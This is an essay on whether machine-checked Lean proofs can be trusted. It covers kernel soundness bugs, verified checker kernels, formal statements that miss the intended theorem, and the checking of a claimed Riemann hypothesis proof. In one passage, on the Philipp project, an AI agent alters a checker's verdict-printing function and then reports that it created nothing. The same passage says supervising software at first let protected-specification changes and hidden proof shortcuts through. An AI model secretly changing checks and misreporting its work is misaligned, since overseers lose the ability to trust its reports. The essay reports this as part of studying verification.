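| Unchecked argument in nested types | July 28 | Didn't have this bug, but an old version accepted the Collatz proof because of another |
| Six mistakes found with OpenAI's cybersecurity AI | August 10 | Caught all six |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | August 21 | Caught both exploits |
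| Faulty test for propositions | August 21 | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | August 21 | Unaffected |

The same release updated the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because the old version could give wrong results in rare cases. It also limited each number in the kernel to 128 megabytes, far more than almost any proof needs.

### Fermat's Last Theorem from an empty string

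Another bug looked just as alarming but was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a proof a few lines long with blue check marks beside it in the editor. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try a new code review method.

The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string of text. If someone asks for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and by running compiled code that it was not. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

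The second half of the argument used a feature called `native_decide`, which accepts a result because a compiled program computed it. The kernel doesn't repeat the computation but takes the result as an extra axiom and correctly checks what follows from it. An axiom audit would have exposed the extra axiom, but someone who trusted the check marks would have been fooled. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

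### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Two days after Gopinathan exposed the Collatz proof, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's design was partly to blame. He thought that Lean's kernel does too much and that storing proofs has little benefit. Paulson helped to develop Isabelle, a proof assistant with the older LCF architecture, and he acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

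An LCF system can discard its proofs because "theorem" is a protected data type in the programming language, and only the kernel's functions can create a value of that type. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B".

These functions can be few and simple because LCF systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light start from a small logic and derive the rest. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for types such as trees. Isabelle instead turns a definition of trees into an operation on sets, proves that there is a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, and uses that set to represent the trees. If the code that does this has a bug, the derivation fails, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson considers deriving types this way safer than postulating them, though it takes more work.

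Paulson also doubted the usual reason for storing proofs, that a second checker can read them. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere but that doesn't work when the first one breaks down, since nanoda had also accepted the Collatz proof.

De Moura concluded the opposite from the same episode. He argued that an independent kernel still helps because the Collatz proof needed a separate bug in each of two programs. He also rejected a proposal to stop users from writing programs that send definitions straight to the kernel, because an attacker could get around any such restriction by altering Lean's saved files or its memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from the front end, and it should do so in its own process, which stored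 proofs make possible.

The bugs found in July and August support parts of both arguments. The Collatz bug and one of the bugs that OpenAI's AI found were in the code for nested types. The exploits of the equality test also used rules that the kernel generates for data types. Paulson's design keeps all of this outside the kernel. But it would not have prevented the counter from overflowing, because every proof assistant needs a runtime and some runtimes will have bugs.

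Paulson's claim about independent checkers soon went out of date. By August 1, nanoda had caught all six mistakes from the first search, and it later caught both exploits of the equality test. Bug hunters had built these exploits, and nobody had tried to pass off the results as real theorems, but the official kernel had still missed the errors.

But independent kernels can fail together more often than de Moura's argument suggests. The official kernel and nanoda both had the faulty test for propositions, so an attacker needed only one trick to get past both. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its code for handling data types was translated from the official kernel. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules may make the same mistakes, just as different grading models tend to accept the same wrong proofs.

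The choice also depends on where proofs come from. An LCF system normally has to run the author's proof script inside the program that creates theorems, and it relies on the programming language to restrict what that script can do. This is fine for mathematicians who write their own proofs, but for a proof from an unknown AI agent, it seems safer to read a plain data file in a separate process. A system can do this and also use a small logic, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the logic their kernels have to implement.

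### con-leche and its consistency proof

Adding more kernels makes a shared bug less likely but can't rule one out, so the developers wanted a kernel proved never to accept a false theorem. The lean4lean project, led by Mario Carneiro, had been working on such a proof for years, but in the summer of 2026 it didn't yet cover the types of data that had caused so much trouble.

Breitner first asked Claude, on July 30, to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a simpler logic based on set theory. For example, if it replaced one expression with another, it would have to prove that both stood for the same set. Whatever the modified program accepted would be correct even if the program had bugs. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow to be practical.

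This attempt did produce a useful tool, lean-inductive-models, which Breitner announced on August 17. It constructs any Lean data type from five very basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for the result. This is close to the honest toil Paulson recommends. The tool caught both exploits of the equality test.

A single proof about Breitner's next kernel, con-leche, covers everything the kernel will ever accept, so it doesn't justify its steps as it goes. De Moura reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under heavy supervision by Breitner.

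The proof shows that con-leche is consistent, in the sense that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions and theorems that a kernel has accepted. In a model, every expression stands for a set, and that set is a member of the set that the expression's type stands for. For example, the type "natural number" could stand for the set of natural numbers, and the expression 2 for one of its members. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. False stands for the empty set, so a proof of False would have to stand for a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

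This rules out every programming mistake in con-leche's checking algorithm that could let a proof of False through. It doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, but people can test that. con-leche accepts all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and uses 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

The consistency proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so Lean could not prove, without such an assumption, that a kernel for its full logic is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states that Lean's logic is equal in strength to ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so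 large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

Earlier work had shown that if either system is consistent, so is the other. Bresolin and Mamino go further and show that Lean can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when this set theory can. Few mathematicians seriously expect anyone to find a contradiction in this theory, but proving that there isn't one requires assuming something at least as strong.

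### con-ron and the compiler

The consistency proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but the program that runs is a compiled version, which depends on Lean's compiler, runtime and arithmetic library. Bugs had already been found in all three, and one runtime bug, the overflowing counter, had made it possible to prove False.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Because that algorithm has a consistency proof, any false theorem that both kernels accept probably comes from a bug in the software underneath rather than from the algorithm they share. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's and Rust's compilers or runtimes have the same bug, so checking a proof with both kernels protects well against this kind of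 error.

Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes the kernels con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project and checks it with all four, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory. A principal who cannot read Lean can't judge these kernels, but could ask someone other than the project's author to run the command with the latest release. However, De Moura writes that the current method of exporting proofs will not scale to libraries with a billion lines, which some people in the Lean community are already proposing.

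In October de Moura also expected the proof for lean4lean to be complete within a few months. Breitner mentions rumors in December that AI had finished the theory behind it, but nobody had published the result. lean4lean follows the official kernel's code very closely, so verifying it should expose remaining mistakes the two share. According to de Moura, an attempt to finish the proof would have exposed the Collatz bug.

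### Verified checkers for other solvers

Many security tools don't use a proof assistant. They translate a question into a long list of constraints and give the list to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy all of them. If the solver finds such values, anyone can check them. If it reports that none exist, which might mean that no attack on a network is possible, there are no values to check.

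Some solvers can supply a certificate with such an answer. Suppose *x* and *y* are each either true or false, and the constraints are:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

A certificate that no values work needs two more lines:

5. *x* (from lines 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from lines 5, 3 and 4)

To test line 5, the checker assumes that *x* is false. Line 1 then requires *y* to be true, but line 2 requires it to be false, so *x* must be true. To test line 6, the checker uses line 5 to set *x* to true. Line 3 then requires *y* to be true, which violates line 4. The solver may have searched through millions of possibilities, but the checker only follows the references.

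In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, built checkers for certificates from several kinds of solver. For each kind of solver, agents wrote a specification in Isabelle, a proof that a checker meeting the specification never approves a false answer, and a slow reference checker. Other agents then wrote a fast version in Rust. A human reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. After the review, the system was supposed to prevent the agents from changing the specifications.

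The agents proved the Rust checkers correct with the tool Verus, which relies on a solver called z3. Philipp's system therefore also checked the certificate for each of z3's answers. It certified all 3,726 answers Verus needed for the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs, using both the Isabelle checker and the Rust checker for almost all of the answers. The example programs were the project's own, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would work on other people's software.

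The project was worthwhile because it found soundness bugs in five existing solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers. The new checkers were not slow, and on one thread the Rust checker for the simplest kind of certificate was as fast as the best unverified one.

The checkers are much too large for de Bruijn's criterion. The Rust code is 7,677 lines long for the simplest kind of certificate, like the example above, and 33,660 and 45,908 lines for the other two, although much of this is presumably proof. In Philipp's system, nobody needs to read the Rust code as long as the specification and the tools that verify the code are right.

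Philipp also tested the system by planting errors in it. The checkers rejected all five false certificates, and a related tool rejected all 39 faulty translations from programs to constraints. The software that supervised the agents at first let through two of three changes to protected specifications, two of four hidden shortcuts in proofs, and all seven tests that didn't test anything. After repairs it stopped all of them, but the repairs were designed for these particular attacks.

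Philipp first planned to use AI agents as attackers, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before that happened, one agent altered the function that prints a checker's verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. Someone who had only the agent's report would not have known about the change.

### Where the checking ends

A verified kernel doesn't by itself end the regress of checkers that Barendregt described. The official Lean kernel, which has not been proved correct, checked Con-leche's proof of correctness. Philipp's checkers ultimately depend on Isabelle's kernel. In both cases, people trust the last program in the chain because they have read it, tried to break it and compared its results with those of other programs.

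The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, and the developers had built con-leche because they found bugs in that kernel. This apparent circularity is a problem only if the proof exploits a bug in the official kernel. It is unlikely to do so by accident, because the bugs found that summer mostly required someone to bypass the front end deliberately. Deliberate exploitation is harder to exclude, because Claude wrote the proof and models can find such bugs, but other kernels can check the proof as well. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a kernel for testing, includes con-leche among its test files. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, a Rust kernel written from scratch, accepts this file in under three minutes. If the file includes the consistency proof, a false proof could have passed both kernels only if a bug affected kiota too.

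Adding another kernel cannot remove the remaining assumptions. The set theory must be consistent, and the compilers and hardware must work well enough not to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Someone also has to read the theorem about the checker and confirm that it covers the program that runs. A theorem can easily fail to do so. In an early version of one checker from Philipp's project, the proof covered the decision to accept or reject a certificate but not the code that reported the decision. When someone swapped the program's two endings, it still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

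## OpenAI's theorem collection and the Navier-Stokes statement

Even a kernel with no bugs checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. Kevin Buzzard's two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem on Xena is easy to catch because it allows 0, which makes it false, so no proof of it would compile.

Suppose someone excluded 0 but wrote that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ* when *n* = 4, instead of whenever *n* ≥ 3. That statement is true, and Fermat proved it in the 17th century. Lean would accept a proof of it under Buzzard's name for the full theorem, "FermatsLastTheorem", without warning, because Lean does not check whether a name matches its statement.

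### Lean code for a different theorem

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had produced. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, and 14 others had needed repairs.

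By Buzzard's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and sometimes it covers only intermediate results. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is consistent with this, since it offers Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more later.

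Paper 194, for example, claims to prove without restrictions Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but anyone who believes the full conjecture because "it comes with Lean code" is relying on a prose proof that no kernel has checked.

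Comparator would not reveal this, because the Lean file that Buzzard cites for paper 194 is one of OpenAI's own challenge files for Comparator, and the statement in it is the corollary. Another mathematician, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a well-known problem in topology, also leaves out the main theorem.

Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. But press coverage could easily have given that impression. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, reports OpenAI's own count of 300 "top-line results" formalized in Lean. If "top-line" means the main theorem of a paper, that count is hard to reconcile with Buzzard's figures, which leave about 252. The two counts may cover different things, but a non-expert who read that 300 results had been formalized in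 Lean could not have known that paper 194's main theorem was not among them.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, the first of which is whether the formal and informal statements match. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done these checks systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a similar collection, at least warns visitors that people still need to verify whether its statements are faithful. It would be more useful to list each paper with the numbered result that the Lean code proves.

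### Short statements with long definitions

Some of OpenAI's statements are easy to compare. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never ruled them out. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake or a trick.

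The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom states the theorem in a few lines of Lean, but the meaning of those lines depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These definitions are among the over 250,000 lines that the file imports from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so a reader cannot rely on definitions that experts have already checked.

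Buzzard's view that Axiom's proof is the best evidence that these definitions are correct makes sense for some kinds of error. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist.

But a proof is no evidence against errors that make the theorem weaker. If a definition added extra groups to the list, or made "simple" narrower than it should be, the theorem would be easier to prove. A separate proof that every group on the list is simple would expose many of these errors. Someone who can't read the definitions could ask an AI for such a proof, but they would need to know to ask for it.

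### Goldbach's conjecture with truncated subtraction

A short statement that uses only standard definitions can also mislead. Karazoupis (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. His version states that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. For example, 20 is 7 + 13.

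His Lean statement in effect requires that *p* + *q* − *n* = 0, rather than *p* + *q* = *n*. These mean the same thing in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction stops at 0 for Lean's natural numbers. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every *n* of 6 or more. When *n* is 20, for example, Lean calculates 6 − 20 as 0.

The proof uses the pair 3 and 3 every time. It has no placeholders and adds no axioms, and all six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator accepted it. This was correct, because the statement is true as written. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it had the correct sum only for 6.

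Since the error was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often such errors happen by accident. A Lean expert would probably spot this one quickly. Karazoupis worries more about a similar change inside a proof of millions of lines, where a single definition could weaken the final theorem.

Someone who cannot read Lean could have caught the error by asking which two primes the proof gives for 20. The answer, 3 and 3, is obviously wrong. This test works only for proofs that supply examples, not for those that show two primes must exist without giving a way to find them.

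### The formal Navier-Stokes theorem

OpenAI had announced an even more famous result on September 8, about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which they call a "blowup". No real fluid can do that, so the equations would stop describing real fluids at a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the problem.

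OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found a proof about 88 hours after the first one started. The successful group had around 10,000 agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the result in Lean. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's energy remains finite, but its speed grows without limit.

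People have since disagreed about whether the Lean proof matches OpenAI's written one and whether the theorem answers the question experts cared about. There has been much less doubt that the formal theorem is proved. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that contains the Lean code, states the theorem in ordinary language: for every positive viscosity (a measure of a fluid's internal friction), there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy continues forever. A companion theorem covers flows that are periodic in space.

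On the day of the announcement, Scientific American wrote that the proof's certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness", and Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI's most detailed critics, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), also accept in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

### A Lean proof that departs from the paper

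They object that the Lean code gives no assurance about OpenAI's written proof, because the two proofs differ. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

They illustrate the problem with the simple theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that relied on factoring the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 but the product is −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

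In OpenAI's case, Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches. One concerns a lemma about a smooth function *F* of two variables that repeats like a wallpaper pattern. The lemma limits the size of another function, *G*, whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is *F*, and of *G*'s first *m* derivatives. This limit depends on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* in the paper, but on the first *m* + 5 in the closest theorem in the Lean code, so the Lean theorem is weaker.

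To see where the extra derivative comes from, think of *F* as a sum of waves of different frequencies:

1. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, a wave of frequency *k* has a size of at most about 1/*k*ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Going from *F* to *G* can multiply the size of this wave by about *k*.
3. Taking *m* derivatives of *G* multiplies it by about *k*ᵐ, which leaves 1/*k*³.
4. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *k* is proportional to *k*, so together they contribute about 1/*k*².
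5. The sum of 1/*k*² over all frequencies is finite, which gives the limit.

The Lean proof uses a more general lemma that reduces each wave to 1/*k*⁴, which is more than the sum needs and requires one more derivative. The paper's own argument for this step appears sound. The difference is probably harmless here because *F* has derivatives of every order, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger limit cannot cite the Lean code for it.

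The other mismatch is in the part of the proof showing that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. The paper and the Lean code use different formulas to limit the effect of pressure. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a special case that is much easier to prove. The AI probably chose the special case to avoid formalizing the published theorem.

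Mismatches like these arise naturally when a model revises a draft until Lean accepts it, because Lean doesn't compare the draft with the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the model can succeed only with a draft that avoids the error.

The mismatches matter to mathematicians who read the paper for its ideas or build on its lemmas, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism. Its repository describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. That description is accurate for the main theorems, but readers could take it to cover the lemmas and the argument too.

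### The problem experts wanted to solve

The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official prize problem in 2000. It lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under statements A and B, solutions always remain smooth when no external force acts on the fluid. Under statements C and D, which allow an external force, solutions can break down. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents, and its system proved C and D.

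Statements A and C are both true if the equations break down only under certain external forces. This possibility now seems more realistic. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blowup disappears if the force is removed. They also showed that OpenAI's method cannot work without a highly contrived force.

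Most experts had been working on the version without a force, because they wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion could cause a blowup. "The Clay Problem is settled," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, "but the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not." Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that uses a force, replied that every known fluid is under some external force, so including one makes sense. But an external force such as gravity is much simpler than the one in the proof.

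Howlett calls the external force a loophole. If so, it was in the official problem for 26 years. OpenAI stated in its announcement that its solution used a force. Comparing the Lean statement with the official text would not expose any error, because the specification gap was between the official text and what most experts wanted to know.

Someone who asked their agent whether AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem could therefore get a correct "yes" and still be misled. A better answer in September 2026 would have been that solutions can blow up under a specially designed force, but nobody knew whether they could without one. OpenAI's agents did settle the version without a force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

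### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that faithful translation into Lean by AI is "harder than any computational problem". They base this claim on a theorem about passages referring to a number that may not exist.

Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial *P* with a variable *n* and at least nine other variables. The textbook defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *P* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and *r* as 1/(*N* + 1). It then remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The equation holds for any number, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists.

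For some polynomials, there is no *N*. A simpler example with only two other variables is *x* + *y* − *n*, which has a solution for every *n* because *x* can be *n* and *y* can be 0. A careless Lean translation would still give *N* a value, because Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. *N* would then be 0 and *r* would be 1, and Lean would accept a proof of an equation about a number that is undefined in the textbook.

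Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to either translate such a passage faithfully or report that it has no faithful translation. The translator must therefore determine whether *N* exists, and they prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial. The proof uses the known result that, for any computer program, there is a polynomial *P* for which *P* = 0 has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. *N* then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

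The halting problem is to decide whether a program stops on a given input, and Turing showed that no algorithm can always do this. Deciding whether a program stops on every input is harder. Someone with a device that solved the halting problem could test the inputs one by one, but if the program stopped on all of them, the testing would never end. The theorem shows that no other way of using the device would solve the problem either. Bastounis and colleagues construct a series of problems whose difficulty increases without limit by making the definition of *N* more complicated.

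These worst-case results rule out a single method that works for every polynomial, but they don't make any particular statement hard to translate. For *x* + *y* − *n*, the answer took one line. Similarly, people can prove that a particular sorting routine always finishes, even though the halting problem is undecidable. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that the Lean version of Navier-Stokes statement C is faithful. An expert can judge whether it is by reading it.

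The result also assumes that the translator must always reach a verdict. A translator that could answer "I don't know" would avoid the problem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one must sometimes do this. The translator could also write the assumption into the statement: "If *N* exists, then the equation is true of *r*." It can write that sentence in Lean without knowing whether *N* exists. The theorem applies to any algorithm, so it doesn't reveal a weakness specific to language models.

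The practical warning is still good and doesn't depend on the theorem. Lean accepts many wrong translations. Some are easy to write by accident because Lean uses default values, such as 0 for an empty set or for 6 − 20.

### People and models that compare statements

Mathematicians who use Lean mostly recommend that people read the statements themselves. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor leave writing formal proofs to AI but advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, because a certificate doesn't show that a statement means what the reader thinks. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman sets a higher standard in his essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority", and would not claim to know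 that OpenAI's results are true without studying them himself.

Having other AI models compare the statements has worked badly in at least one large project. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta announced in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta relied mainly on other models to check whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon objected. Jack McCarthy examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had apparently proved only what was already in Mathlib.

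Models may do better when someone directs them to a specific passage. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to describe each of the two Navier-Stokes mismatches, whereas Bastounis and colleagues call checking such examples by hand "delicate and highly time consuming". But they had told the model which lemma and which formula they suspected, and a person who cannot read the proof would not know which passages to suspect.

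## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. It gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

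Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers unpacked the archive and found 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and no comments. Alpöge had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages but chose not to publish it, and he admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. His four-page note made little sense to other mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column quotes one expert as writing, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." The timing also raised suspicion because Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before, but Alpöge called the cynical explanation false.

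The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The certification answers four questions about AI-generated Lean code that Kevin Buzzard had posted on his blog eight days before the release. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them roughly as follows:

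1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### A statement older than its proof

In Mathlib, the hypothesis is one sentence: if the zeta function, written ζ, equals zero at a complex number other than 1 or a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then that number has a real part of ½. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, like the coordinates of a point on a map, so the hypothesis means that all these zeros lie on one vertical line.

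The exclusions need the most careful reading, because each one leaves less to prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes them one at a time and proves in Lean what changes.

The statement would be false if it did not exclude the negative even numbers. The zeta function is zero at those numbers, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, but their real parts are not ½. For example, the real part of −2 is −2.

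The formal statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction divides by zero at that point, and Lean defines the result of that division as 0, which makes ζ(1) about −0.977. David Loeffler, who built the construction with Michael Stoll, first announced the statement without this exclusion, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value isn't 0, the statements with and without the exclusion are equivalent, which can be proved in Lean.

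*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented this work in a journal 16 months before Alpöge's release, so the prover could not have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Experts had also examined the statement before any famous result depended on it. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll proved Dirichlet's theorem on arithmetic progressions, an older result about primes, and a serious mistake in their definitions would probably have hindered that proof. The definitions behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups had no such history.

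People also tested the result without relying on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. According to Maier, they combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which Guy Robin had shown to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The combined proof passed a full run of Comparator. The inequality can be stated using only school arithmetic and logarithms. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For *n* = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,880. If Mathlib's zeta function had been defined incorrectly, the derivation would almost certainly have failed.

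The release contains four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis in slightly different notation. The other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Their statements were new, so nobody had vetted them in advance. Artificial Wasteland checked these too. One of them covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it also covered zeros whose real part is exactly 0, because some of these functions have zeros there.

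Together, the five statements take up about 20 lines, which an expert can read in a few minutes. Maier warns that the extended result is often called the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but that this name can also refer to claims about much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

Few Lean projects start with a statement this well tested. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

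### The build and the challenge file

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed record of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He reports that all 175,187 modules (the individual Lean files) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies. A modified copy of Mathlib could have changed the definition of the zeta function, and so the meaning of the theorem, without changing the theorem's wording.

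By the following afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that everyone got the same export of the finished proof. Maier adds that a second build, inside a sandbox with no network access, produced the same export. This is good evidence that the code behaved the same way on different machines and fetched nothing from outside.

Establishing which theorem the code proves requires comparing it with a trusted statement. The community wrote the statements in a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib, which avoided the mistake of extracting them from the prover's own finished work. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in the kernel con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

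Torres points out that Alpöge's release had no written proof, so it avoided the kind of mismatch between written and formal proofs that critics found in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result.

### Which kernels accepted the proof

The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge's code targets Lean 4.33.1, the August release that fixed the last of the known bugs from that summer that made it possible to prove False. This was reassuring because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips the front end's usual checks, so only the kernel checks it. Most of that summer's kernel bugs had involved bypassing the front end, so it was worth running several kernels.

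Sutherland's record shows how far they had got by 22:05 UTC on November 20:

| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled modules, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, built for Lean 4.33.1 | Compiled modules, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
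| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Declined |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Compiled modules | Could not read the older version's core library |
| Official kernel, ordinary and hardened versions | Full export | Still running |
| Comparator | Challenge and full export | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

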